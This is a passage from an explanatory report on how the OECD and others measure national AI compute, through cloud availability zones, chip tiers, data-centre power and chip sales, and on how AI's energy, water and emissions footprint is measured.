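|---|---|---|---|---|
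| 1 (high) | yes | yes | yes | A100, H100, B300 |
| 2 (medium) | no | yes | yes | V100, A10, L4 |
| 3 (low) | no | no | yes | T4, AWS Inferentia |
| 4 (none) | no | no | no | Tesla P4, Tesla P100 |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, for example to adapt it to legal documents. The OECD assigns each zone to the tier of its best chip, so a zone that offers both an H100 and a T4 is in Tier 1. Zones without any GPU form a fifth category. The OECD then adds up the zones in each country and calculates the share in each tier.

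Counting zones gives more detail than counting regions. Suppose a cloud region has three zones and only one of them offers H100s. The older method records one region with H100s, while the newer one records one Tier 1 zone out of three. Automation also makes frequent updates practical, and the OECD says it updates the data on a regular schedule.

However, the coverage changed along with the unit:

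| | 2023 pilot | 2025 working paper | OECD.AI now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Cloud region | Cloud region | Availability zone |
| Providers in all three | AWS, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Tencent | AWS, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Tencent | AWS, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Tencent |
| Other providers | Huawei | Huawei, OVH, Hetzner, Exoscale | Baidu, Exoscale |
| Source | Websites and customer interfaces | Websites and customer interfaces | Automated API queries |

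The count no longer includes Huawei, but the OECD plans to add it back in a future update, along with other providers such as the American companies CoreWeave and Oracle. The figure of 70% of cloud spending covers the nine providers in the working paper and does not apply to the current seven.

These gaps affect some countries more than others. The data exclude Huawei, so they probably understate the compute available in China, and the list of chips includes none of Huawei's own. OVH and Hetzner are European, so a European country that depends on them may appear to have less compute than it does. CoreWeave specialises in renting out GPUs, so omitting it matters more for AI than its share of general cloud spending would suggest.

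The OECD publishes the full list of accelerators its queries have found, which shows how the market has changed since the pilot. The list includes newer NVIDIA chips such as the H200, B200 and B300, as well as chips from Google, Amazon, AMD, Intel and Tencent that the pilot did not look for. At least one provider now offers the A800, which the 2023 census did not find anywhere, but the H800 is still absent from the list.

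### What a share of zones leaves out

Suppose Country A has one availability zone, which offers one type of Tier 1 chip, and Country B has 100 zones, 40 of which offer Tier 1 chips.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Availability zones | 1 | 100 |
| Zones in Tier 1 | 1 | 40 |
| Share of zones in Tier 1 | 100% | 40% |

Country A has the higher share, although Country B has 40 times as many Tier 1 zones. Suppose Country A's zone held 16 A40s and each of Country B's Tier 1 zones held 5,000 B300s, which are far more powerful. Country B would then have 200,000 of these chips, but the shares would still be 100% and 40%.

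The share can also move in the wrong direction. If Country B opened 20 new zones for ordinary business software, its share would drop to 33%, even though it had lost no compute. If it closed its 60 lower-tier zones instead, its share would rise to 100% without adding any chips.

The same result can occur with real countries. Israel's only region in the 2023 census offered the A100, so applying the same formula to regions would give Israel 100%. The United States would score between 67% and 81%, depending on how many of its regions offered the H100 but not the A100, and China would score 25%. Israel's higher score would not show that it had more AI compute than the United States.

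The share measures only how common advanced chips are among the sites where providers already operate in a country. An official who wants to know whether local customers have a choice of sites should look at the number of Tier 1 zones instead. The OECD's method also yields totals by country, which should always appear beside the percentages.

Even the totals should be read with care because zones vary in size. The OECD notes that one zone may contain one data centre or several, and each provider decides where a zone begins and ends. If two providers rent space in the same building, it can appear as two zones. The OECD also publishes figures for specific GPU models, but these count the zones that offer each model. A figure of 60 for the H100 would mean that 60 zones have at least some H100s, and those zones could hold a few hundred of the chips or several hundred thousand.

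### How good are the tiers?

The top tier is broad enough to include both the A40, a 2020 chip that NVIDIA also sold for graphics work, and the B300, which NVIDIA designed for the largest AI clusters. According to NVIDIA's data sheets, the B300 does more than ten times as many 16-bit operations per second. A zone whose best chips are A40s therefore gets the same tier as a zone full of B300s, although only the second would much interest a frontier developer. The OECD's label is still literally correct, because both chips can train a model of some size.

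Speed alone does not explain how the OECD assigns chips to tiers. It places NVIDIA's A30 in Tier 2, below the A40, although the A30 is slightly faster at 16-bit arithmetic according to the data sheets. The A40 may rank higher because it has twice the memory and can hold a larger model. The OECD does not publish a minimum speed or memory for each tier, so outsiders would have trouble predicting where it would place a new chip.

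The OECD lists Google's TPU v3 in both Tier 1, for chips capable of training, and Tier 2, for chips that are not. This looks like a clerical error. It would make no difference in a zone that also offered a newer Tier 1 chip, but a zone whose best chip was a TPU v3 could be placed in either tier, and the distinction between these tiers is the most important in the classification. In a country with only one or two zones, that could change the result completely.

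The lower tiers make sense only in relation to current models, so a tier is best read as a judgement about what a typical customer would now use a chip for. Tier 4 is supposed to contain chips that can't run AI workloads, but it includes the P100. Google researchers used eight P100s in 2017 to train the first transformer, the design behind today's language models. The V100 is in Tier 2, which is consistent with how the pilot treated it.

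Such judgements have to change as models grow. If the OECD leaves the A40 and A100 in Tier 1 indefinitely, more and more countries will reach the top tier with chips that no leading developer would choose. If it moves old chips down, a country's share may fall even though its machines haven't changed. The OECD's counts by chip model reduce the problem because users can choose their own cutoff. A researcher interested in frontier training might count only the H200 and newer chips.

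### The case for the method

The OECD argues that the region count is more reliable and transparent than the alternatives, uses data that are easier to get, and costs little. Another researcher can look up the same region and check whether it offers an H100, but nobody can check an anonymous company's estimate of its own computing in this way. The count also applies the same rule in every country, assigning compute to the country where the zone is. This solves one of the problems that the blueprint left open when it let each government decide what counted as domestic.

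Automated queries strengthen the case for repeating the count, but rerunning the procedure cannot reproduce a past result. Providers change their offers often, and the OECD warns that its periodic snapshots may pick up changes late. It also advises caution when comparing different versions of the data. To check an old figure, a researcher would need a saved copy of the providers' responses from that day.

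The main limitation, which the OECD states in both versions, is that the data show whether a type of chip is present but not how many there are. Providers do not publish quantities through their APIs. Lehdonvirta and colleagues' interviewees said that cloud companies treat these numbers as highly confidential, and that some regions have so few GPUs that only a limited number of customers can use them, or only models of a limited size can be trained there in a reasonable time. A listing therefore does not guarantee that a customer can rent even a small cluster.

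The pilot also omits network speed and the size of the largest cluster a customer can rent. The OECD's tiers describe single chips, so a Tier 1 zone may still be unable to host a large training run.

The census can also miss compute used for frontier models. Lehdonvirta and colleagues chose public clouds partly because much of the leading work takes place with Google, Microsoft and Amazon, through partnerships with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But the census covers what these companies offer to everyone, which may not include a cluster reserved for one partner. The researchers mention a cluster for ChatGPT on which Microsoft claimed to have spent hundreds of millions of dollars. They add that companies sometimes open such clusters to other customers once their own demand has fallen, so the most advanced hardware may enter the public data only after its first use.

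The OECD plans to add estimates of energy use and data-centre capacity. With these, it could at least distinguish a zone with a few racks of GPUs from a very large site, although data centres also power machines that aren't used for AI.

### The OECD.AI Index

The OECD intended the cloud data to feed into a broader index of national AI policy. According to an early description of the OECD's *AI Index*, existing measures did not capture compute, among other things, and the index would inform a review of the OECD's AI principles in 2024. The index came too late for that review, as the OECD (2026) published the technical paper on 19 February 2026. The index is now online.

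The index combines 28 indicators into five components, one for each of the OECD's recommendations to governments. Compute fits most naturally under the recommendation on the digital ecosystem for AI. How much compute affects a country's result depends on the weights and on how the OECD fills in missing values. If the index used the share of Tier 1 zones as an indicator, a country whose only zone was Tier 1 would get the maximum score on that indicator.

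The index covers only OECD members for now, so it leaves out China, which had more GPU-equipped cloud regions than any other country in the 2023 census. The OECD says the index is not a ranking or an absolute measure of how well a country has carried out the recommendations. It updates the index every year and warns that year-to-year changes need careful interpretation because the indicators and data may also change. For example, if an update adds Huawei to the cloud data, some countries' counts of Tier 1 zones could rise because of zones that had existed for years.

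## Do other ways of counting national compute give the same picture?

Methods that estimate the quantity of AI compute give broadly similar results. The United States has roughly three quarters of the world's total, and China is second with 10–15%. Counting cloud regions gives a different picture, because China had more regions with GPUs than the United States in 2023. Below the top two, a country's rank can differ greatly between methods.

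Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. It uses public reports of clusters, satellite images of data centres and figures on chip sales. Agreement between its datasets is useful, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected researchers would be.

### Clusters that owners have made public

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public information and covers about 500 clusters from 2019 to early 2025. Lennart Heim, a co-author, had also contributed to the OECD's blueprint. The paper's main sources were company announcements, Top500 entries with large numbers of GPUs and Epoch's list of notable AI models. For each cluster, the team looked up the type and number of chips, then multiplied the number by the chip's advertised peak speed.

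To qualify, a cluster had to be on a single campus and, when it opened, be at least 1% as fast as the world's leading AI cluster. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100 and H200 chips, so a new cluster needed the equivalent of about 2,000 of those chips.

By location, the United States had about 75% of the total speed in the dataset in March 2025, and China had about 15%. The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. If the figure is 15%, the American share of the true total could in theory be from 11% to 96%, depending on where the missing clusters are. The real uncertainty is much smaller because the country shares were checked against other data, but coverage is uneven. The dataset includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and it probably covers governments better than companies.

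China is especially hard to measure this way. Its measured share rose from about 20% at the start of 2019 to 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to 15%. The peak may have been real or an effect of missing data. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure.

The size of the gap also depends on numerical precision. At 16 bits, the American clusters in the dataset had 4.8 times the combined speed of the Chinese ones. The paper also converts speeds into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of NVIDIA H100s that would match a machine's peak speed at 8 bits. On that scale the United States had 850,000 and China 110,000, a ratio of 7.7. Chips without a fast 8-bit mode count for less on this scale, and more of the Chinese clusters probably used them. Colossus alone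 made up nearly a quarter of the American total, so finding or missing one machine of that size would change the result noticeably.

### Data centres seen from above

Epoch's newer dataset covers whole data centres and depends less on what owners choose to announce. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that analysts find a site through news reports, other databases or satellite images, then look for company statements and permits, such as the air-quality permits that diesel generators require. They also count the cooling units outside the buildings and measure their fans. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so analysts can use the cooling equipment to estimate the site's IT power, which is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling.

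At a Google site in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But when they mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model gave a capacity of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external fans to count, though one building can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

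Epoch estimates that the dataset covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That is well above the older dataset's coverage, but the newer dataset is less suitable for comparing countries. Most of its sites are in the United States, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives a minimum size of roughly 100 MW at full buildout, with a lower threshold in other countries. Country totals could therefore leave out a 60 MW site in Texas but include one of the same size in Malaysia.

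The ranking lists sites rather than countries. In early November 2026, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle ranked first with 1,037 MW, and Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) site in Memphis, ranked second with 946 MW. Epoch AI now gives 1,246 MW for Colossus 2, which puts it first, and a total of 15.7 GW for all 99 sites in the dataset.

### Turning megawatts into FLOP/s

An accelerator's rated power covers only the chip. Its server also contains ordinary processors, memory and network parts, and the site needs other IT equipment outside the servers. For NVIDIA's GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies the accelerators' power by 1.53 to get server power, and by another 1.14 to include the other equipment. Each GB200 accelerator is rated at 1.2 kW, so it needs about 2.09 kW of IT power in total.

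For Colossus 2 at 946 MW, Epoch's estimate from August to early November 2026, the calculation has three steps:

1. Divide the IT power by the power per installed accelerator: 946,000 kW ÷ 2.09 kW ≈ 452,000 accelerators.
2. Multiply by the peak 8-bit speed of each: 452,000 × 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 2.26 × 10^21 FLOP/s.
3. Divide by the H100's 8-bit speed, 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s, to get about 1.14 million H100e.

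Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 1.112 million H100e, or 2.20 × 10^21 operations per second. Epoch had better evidence than power alone, because SpaceX's stock-market filing described 440,000 GB200 and GB300 chips and about 830 MW of what Epoch takes to be server power. Multiplying 830 MW by 1.14 gives 946 MW. Because the chip count and the power figure come from the same document, their agreement doesn't confirm either. The equipment on the site provides independent evidence. Epoch estimates that the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the electricity supply about 900 MW, both fairly close to the company's account.

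Without the filing, an analyst would have to guess the chips from the owner and the date. The guess matters a great deal, as the results for 946 MW of other chips show:

| Chip | IT power per installed chip | Number of chips | Peak 8-bit speed of the site | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.56 kW | 607,000 | 0.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 0.46 million |
| NVIDIA H100 | 1.27 kW | 743,000 | 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 0.74 million |
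| NVIDIA GB200 | 2.09 kW | 452,000 | 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 1.14 million |
| Google TPU v7 | 1.67 kW | 566,000 | 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 1.32 million |

The H100 row uses the chip's rated power of 0.7 kW and the overhead of 1.82 from Epoch AI's *Estimation*. The Huawei row scales up the figures for Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, as they stood before a revision in November, and the Google row scales up those for Anthropic's site at Lake Mariner. Both sets of figures come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

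An analyst who knew only the power would not expect Huawei chips in Memphis, so the plausible range is 0.74 to 1.32 million H100e. If the power estimate could also be wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the range widens to 0.53 to 1.85 million. These are outer limits, since both errors would have to be in the same direction to reach them.

In November 2026, Epoch cut its estimate for a Huawei site at Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e after revising the mix of chips there. Its estimate of the site's power hardly changed, falling from 199 to 197 MW.

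### Chips sold

Sales data avoid the problem of finding every building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales covers flagship AI chips from NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. For NVIDIA, the largest seller, Epoch takes the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing, splits it among chip models based on comments to investors, and divides each model's share by an estimated price.

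The estimated number of chips is sensitive to the assumed price. Epoch estimates that NVIDIA earned about $126 billion from its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. That would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. NVIDIA's chief executive said the company had sold 4 million by October 2025, excluding China, and Epoch's model gives 4.3 million. For the next generation, Blackwell, the model gives 2.54 million, about 15% below the 3 million he disclosed. These are reasonable matches, but Epoch has the most confidence in its estimates for NVIDIA and the least in those for Amazon's Trainium chips.

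In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative world sales at more than 15 million H100e. Epoch calculates that its data-centre dataset covers 46% of the world's compute by using its sales data as the world total, so any error in the sales data would also affect that percentage. Chips are also sold before they are in use, and Epoch assumes a one-quarter delay between sale and deployment.

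Epoch AI can't tell from a sale where the chip will go, so it uses customs records and data on domestic production to divide the total between countries. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that summarises the same research, reports that the American share of new compute was 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024 and rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

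Smuggling is the main weakness of customs data. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute, so the uncertainty about smuggling is large compared with the country's total.

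### The Tony Blair Institute's benchmark

The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) is more useful to a government that cares less about its share of the world's chips than about what stops it from getting more. It benchmarks 67 countries, up from 55 in the first edition, which the institute produced with the research firm Omdia in 2023. The indicators include growth in the number of servers, demand for AI skills, availability of clean energy and energy independence.

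The institute found that 60% of installed servers were in Europe and North America, which have 17% of the world's population. This figure isn't comparable with Epoch's 72% or 75%, because it combines two continents and counts servers rather than measuring AI speed. A server count can fall as AI capacity rises. According to the institute, Switzerland, Ireland, the Netherlands and Canada were replacing large numbers of inefficient servers with fewer machines designed for AI.

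The institute also had difficulty benchmarking China, whose development it calls increasingly opaque. It found that the United States had announced 5,796 MW of data centres to be built over three years, more than the known plans of all the other countries in the benchmark combined, but it had to exclude China from that comparison.

### Countries that change places

The results differ partly because the methods use different units and dates.

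| Method | Period | United States | China | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with GPUs (Lehdonvirta and colleagues) | October 2023 | 22 of 101 regions | 27 of 101 regions | Public clouds of six providers |
| Known clusters (Pilz and colleagues) | March 2025 | about 75% of speed | about 15% of speed | 10–20% of world capacity |
| Data centres (Epoch AI) | December 2026 | most sites | few sites | 46% of world capacity (30–79%) |
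| Chip deliveries (Epoch AI) | since 2022 | 72% of speed | about 10% of speed | Sales by six chip designers, plus customs and production data |
| Servers (Tony Blair Institute) | 2024 | 60% together with the rest of North America and Europe | opaque | 67 countries |

China ranks first by number of cloud regions with a GPU but a distant second by speed. Slower chips explain much of the difference. According to Banyan Hill, China has received 18% of the world's AI chips since 2022 but less than 10% of the computing power.

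Comparing countries by electrical power would probably make China look stronger than comparing them by speed, because Huawei's chips do less work per watt than NVIDIA's. The Horinger site has 18% of the IT power that Colossus 2 had in August but only 7% of its speed.

Counting by user would also raise China's total. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated a supply of about 2.8 million H100e, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A companion article reached nearly the same figure by estimating demand from Chinese models, though ChinaTalk is confident in the number only to within an order of magnitude. In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put the rented chips at roughly a fifth of China's supply. A count by location assigns those chips to the countries that host them, particularly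 in Southeast Asia.

The Nordic countries rank much higher in Europe by data centre power than by public cloud presence. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts publicly known AI data centres of at least 10 MW in Europe and projects that their total capacity will reach about 2 GW by the end of 2026. Most of the current capacity is in the Nordics. In the 2023 cloud census, none of the listed GPUs were in Finland or Norway. Three years of construction explain some of the difference, and the public cloud lists may also omit data centres that serve one large customer.

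The 2 GW figure for all of Europe is about the same as the UK government's estimate for Britain alone in 2025. The two are compatible only because the British figure covers all data-centre capacity suitable for AI, a much broader category than the known AI sites counted in the European figure.

Counting planned data centres as if they already existed causes even larger distortions. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranks the United Arab Emirates second in the world with 23.1 million H100e, which is too high to be consistent with Epoch AI's estimate for the entire world in January 2026. The total almost certainly includes two planned phases of a campus in Abu Dhabi, which Epoch AI lists as due in 2029 and 2030 with a combined 22.5 million H100e.

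In the same ranking, Saudi Arabia is ahead of South Korea by speed but behind it by power, again mostly because of planned projects. Epoch gives the same estimate, 5.1 million H100e, for a 3 GW project in South Korea planned for 2028 and a 1.5 GW project in Saudi Arabia planned for 2031. It bases these very rough figures on power and completion date, assuming that later chips will be more efficient. A country's rank can therefore change when a planned opening moves by a few years, even if no chips have been bought for the project.

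### Choosing a method

The OECD's count suits a university or small firm that wants to know whether it can rent an advanced chip in its own country. The estimates of quantity don't show this, because they include machines that only their owners can use. Chip deliveries are the better guide for comparing the totals of large countries, since they don't depend on finding each cluster. Someone looking for places where a very large training run could happen needs data on individual sites, and an electricity planner needs data on those sites' power demand. The Tony Blair Institute's indicators are better suited to identifying shortages of skills or energy.

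The cloud count is weakest on the largest clusters. The five largest sites Epoch lists, by speed, are Colossus 2, Stargate Abilene, New Carlisle, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, with a combined 4.85 million H100e. Three of them, with 67% of that total, belong to SpaceXAI, Oracle and Meta, which the OECD does not currently cover. Even if the OECD adds Oracle as planned, its count may miss the chips at Abilene that Oracle has set aside for OpenAI.

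Amazon and Microsoft own the other two sites. The OECD's data covers both companies, but these sites may barely change its figures either. Each site has the computing power of more than 750,000 H100s, but even if the companies offered the chips to everyone, the sites would add at most a few top-tier zones in a country that already has many.

Ownership doesn't show who uses a cluster either. Colossus 2 serves Anthropic and the software company Cursor as well as SpaceXAI, though it is not a public cloud. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Contracts between chip owners and developers are often secret, so an analyst who had identified every chip in a building might still not know which company was training a model there.

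## What does the OECD measure of AI's environmental footprint?

The OECD has mostly set out what others should measure. Its main work on the subject, *Measuring the Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Compute and Applications* (2022), came out a few months before the blueprint, and the same expert group worked on it with help from GPAI. The paper sorts AI's environmental effects into types, lists indicators for them and collects estimates from companies and researchers. Its only new data come from the expert group's survey.

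### Direct and indirect impacts

Direct impacts come from the equipment, and the OECD follows them through four stages.

Production includes mining, refining, chipmaking and assembly. One estimate in the OECD's review attributes about 20 million tonnes of CO2e to the production of the world's data centres, or about 15% of their total emissions in 2015. (CO2e, or carbon-dioxide equivalent, converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming.) Production's share grows as operators switch to cleaner electricity. At Meta, emissions from suppliers and other outside activities rose from 44% of the company's total in 2017 to 99% in 2020. The OECD thinks this is probably because Meta bought more clean energy, which reduced its other emissions.

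Transport accounts for under 5% of lifetime emissions in the few estimates available. Operation uses electricity and water, and researchers have studied it far more than the other stages. Disposal adds to electronic waste, about a quarter of which comes from information and communication technology. The OECD found indicators specific to AI only for operation, and the figures for the other three stages cover computing equipment in general.

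Indirect impacts come from what people use AI for, and they can be good or bad. An electricity company might use AI to balance its grid, while an oil company might use it to find more oil. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) cites an estimate by Microsoft employees that a single deal with Exxon Mobil could cause emissions equal to 640% of Microsoft's carbon-removal target for the year. Microsoft did not include these emissions in its carbon accounts.

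The OECD proposes measuring indirect impacts by comparing the energy, water, carbon and other resources that an AI application saves with those it uses. To calculate this, an analyst has to know what would have happened without the application. Consultancies' estimates for the whole economy range from a 4% cut in emissions by 2030 (PwC) to a 16% cut by 2025 (Capgemini). The OECD notes that their methods vary and are often secret, so these percentages are too unreliable to compare with measured electricity use.

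The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, gives a more cautious estimate in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. It calculates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is roughly 3,600 terawatt-hours (TWh), nearly four times the electricity the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. But the saving depends on companies overcoming barriers to wider use of AI, whereas the data centre figure is the IEA's central projection.

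### The main indicators

Most of the OECD's indicators for operation are either amounts, such as kilowatt-hours of electricity, or ratios of a data centre's consumption to the energy its computing equipment uses.

| Indicator | How to calculate it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity consumption | Kilowatt-hours over a period | Says nothing about how clean the electricity is |
| Power usage effectiveness (PUE) | Energy for the whole facility ÷ energy for computing equipment | Ignores how much work the equipment does |
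| Carbon usage effectiveness (CUE) | Emissions from the facility's energy ÷ energy for computing equipment | Excludes emissions from making the equipment |
| Water usage effectiveness (WUE) | Litres of water ÷ kilowatt-hours for computing equipment | Ignores whether water is scarce locally |
| Materials and waste | Tonnes of electronic waste; recycling rate; share of recycled materials | Rarely separates AI equipment from the rest |

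A PUE of 1.0 means that all the energy goes to the computing equipment and none to cooling or other overhead. The OECD gives the example of a data centre in a former Norwegian mine that uses cold seawater for cooling and guarantees a PUE of 1.15.

A site's PUE can get worse even as its total energy consumption falls. Suppose a site uses 100 MWh for computing and 20 MWh for overhead, which gives a PUE of 1.2. If more efficient chips halve the computing energy and the overhead stays the same, total consumption drops from 120 to 70 MWh, but the PUE rises to 1.4. The OECD warns that relying on only a few indicators could have unintended consequences.

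Water figures need similar care because data centres use water directly for cooling and indirectly through power stations, and a company may count only the cooling. Withdrawal figures are also higher than consumption figures, because some of the withdrawn water returns to the local system. In surveys the OECD cites, only 33–50% of operators compile and report any water figures.

### From chip-hours to emissions

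The hypothetical cluster used earlier to explain training compute can also show how to estimate a training run's emissions. It had 1,000 accelerators and ran for 90 days at 40% utilisation, performing about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Assume that:

- the accelerators are H100s and, with their share of the other computing equipment, each draws 1.27 kW throughout, as in Epoch AI's estimate
- the data centre has a PUE of 1.2 and a WUE of 0.4 litres per kWh
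- the local grid emits 0.4 kg of CO2e per kWh.

The calculation then has four steps:

1. Chip-hours: 1,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 2.16 million.
2. Energy for computing equipment: 2.16 million × 1.27 kW ≈ 2.74 million kWh, or 2.74 GWh.
3. Energy for the whole facility: 2.74 GWh × 1.2 ≈ 3.29 GWh.
4. Emissions: 3.29 million kWh × 0.4 kg ≈ 1,320 tonnes of CO2e.

The site would also use about 1.1 million litres of water (2.74 million kWh × 0.4 litres). The energy figure is probably somewhat high, since chips rarely draw full power for 90 days straight, but it leaves out failed runs and earlier experiments. The emissions figure excludes emissions from manufacturing the hardware. Luccioni and colleagues put a GPU's life at about five years, so an analyst could assign this 90-day run about 5% of those manufacturing emissions.

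The choice of grid has the largest effect on emissions. At 0.05 kg per kWh, the same run would emit only 165 tonnes. An outsider who knew only that a run emitted 1,320 tonnes could not tell whether it was this run or one eight times larger on the cleaner grid. Electricity use is a better guide to compute, but estimating compute from it still requires knowing the type of chip and its utilisation.

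Accounting rules can change the emissions figure further. Many companies match their annual electricity use with purchases of renewable energy, so they could report almost no emissions from this run even if a coal-fired power station supplied the electricity at night. The OECD notes that a significant share of the electricity these companies use can still come from non-renewable sources. Google has matched its annual use since 2017 and later set a much stricter target of running on carbon-free energy at every hour by 2030.

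### What evidence did the OECD have in 2022?

The OECD had almost no figures for AI alone. The best came from Google, which said that machine learning accounted for less than 15% of its energy use. The OECD states this correctly in the body of its report but changes it to "about 15%" in the executive summary, which turns an upper limit into an estimate. Its blog post *Can AI help save the planet?* (2022) repeats the mistake.

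Business customers of an unnamed cloud provider spent an estimated 7–10% of their computing budgets on AI. AI's share of their electricity use may differ, because the amount of electricity used per dollar varies between types of machine. The breakdown also doesn't quite match the total, since 3–4.5% for training and 4–4.5% for inference add up to 7–9%.

There was more evidence on data centres as a whole. They used about 1% of the world's electricity, but far more in some countries, reaching 11% of metered consumption in Ireland in 2021. Estimates for China were hard to reconcile with the world total. A Chinese state research institute estimated that the country's data centres used 200 TWh in 2020, while the IEA estimated 200–250 TWh for the whole world. The OECD suggests that the Chinese figure may include 5G networks and bitcoin mining, or that the world estimates were too low.

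From this review, the OECD identified five gaps in measurement:

- There are no common standards, so organisations use different terms and indicators.
- Governments, companies and researchers collect too little data, both nationally and on individual models.
- It is difficult to separate AI from other computing.
- Most studies cover only energy and emissions during operation, and neglect water, biodiversity, mining and disposal.
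- Experts from advanced economies do most of the analysis, although the OECD expects emerging economies to suffer a disproportionate share of the harm.

The difficulty most relevant to counting compute is separating AI from other computing, and the same problem arose in the blueprint the following year.

### Is electricity demand still flat?

The OECD wrote in 2022 that data centres' share of electricity use had stayed flat at around 1% despite large growth in their workloads, but this is no longer true.

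| Year | Data-centre electricity | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 194 TWh | 1% |
| 2020 | 200–250 TWh | 1% |
| 2024 | 415 TWh | about 1.5% |
| 2025 | 485 TWh | not stated |
| 2030 (projected) | 950 TWh | about 3% |

All the figures come from the IEA, and the OECD's review includes those for 2014 and 2020. Data centres' electricity consumption rose by 17% in 2025, while total electricity consumption rose by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity than in 2024, and the IEA expects their consumption to triple between 2025 and 2030.

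The growth may have started before the OECD wrote its report. The IEA now estimates that data centres' electricity consumption has risen by about 12% a year since 2017. A steady rise at that rate would put consumption at about 190 TWh in 2017 and 260 TWh in 2020, slightly above the range in the OECD's review. The average does not show when consumption grew fastest, but the assumption that demand was flat fits the years up to about 2018 better than later years.

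The gap between the United States and China is much narrower in electricity than in AI compute. In 2024 the United States accounted for 45% of global data-centre electricity use, China for 25% and Europe for 15%. The American share of AI computing speed was roughly three quarters and the Chinese share 10–15%, according to the estimates discussed earlier. It helps explain the difference that electricity figures include ordinary web hosting and storage, and that Chinese AI chips do less work per watt. China's 25% comes to about 104 TWh, half of what the Chinese institute reported for 2020, so the two figures must cover different things.

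Since 2022, the OECD has done less work on AI's environmental footprint than on counting cloud compute. Its page on AI compute and the environment describes an effort by the expert group to gather energy consumption data from major AI computing companies, but gives no results. The OECD also worked with the IEA to estimate one indirect effect. The IEA calculates that if AI speeds up economic growth, world energy demand could be 1–4% higher in 2035 than otherwise. Most of the extra growth would be in services and in rich countries, where growth takes less additional energy.

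### How much energy does one query use?

Some developers have begun to publish figures for their own models, but they count different things. In August 2025 Google put the median text prompt in its Gemini apps at 0.24 watt-hours (Wh). This included the accelerators, the servers' ordinary processors and memory, idle machines in reserve and the data centre's overhead. It excluded training, the networks outside the data centre and the user's device. When Google counted only the active accelerators, the figure fell to 0.10 Wh. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query without explaining what it covered, so the two companies' figures cannot establish that Gemini is more efficient.

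In July 2025, the French developer Mistral published a life-cycle assessment of its model Mistral Large 2. Mistral estimated that training the model and 18 months of use produced 20,400 tonnes of CO2e, and that a reply of about a page produced 1.14 grams, excluding the user's device. The assessment also covered water and raw materials, so it comes closer to covering the OECD's four stages than Google's or OpenAI's figures do.

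The differences are even larger for water. Google reported that cooling its data centres uses 0.26 millilitres per median prompt, while Mistral reported 45 millilitres per reply. Luccioni and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate of 10–50 millilitres per query for the older model GPT-3. Models and prompts differ, but much of the gap probably comes from whether the analyst includes water used to generate electricity and make hardware.

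A median can also obscure the most energy-intensive uses. The IEA reports that video generation, reasoning and agentic tasks (those in which a model carries out many steps on its own) can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. If 99 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and one uses 240 Wh, the median is 0.24 Wh but the average is about 2.6 Wh. To estimate a company's total consumption, an analyst would need the average energy per query and the number of queries.

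### Do efficiency gains reduce total consumption?

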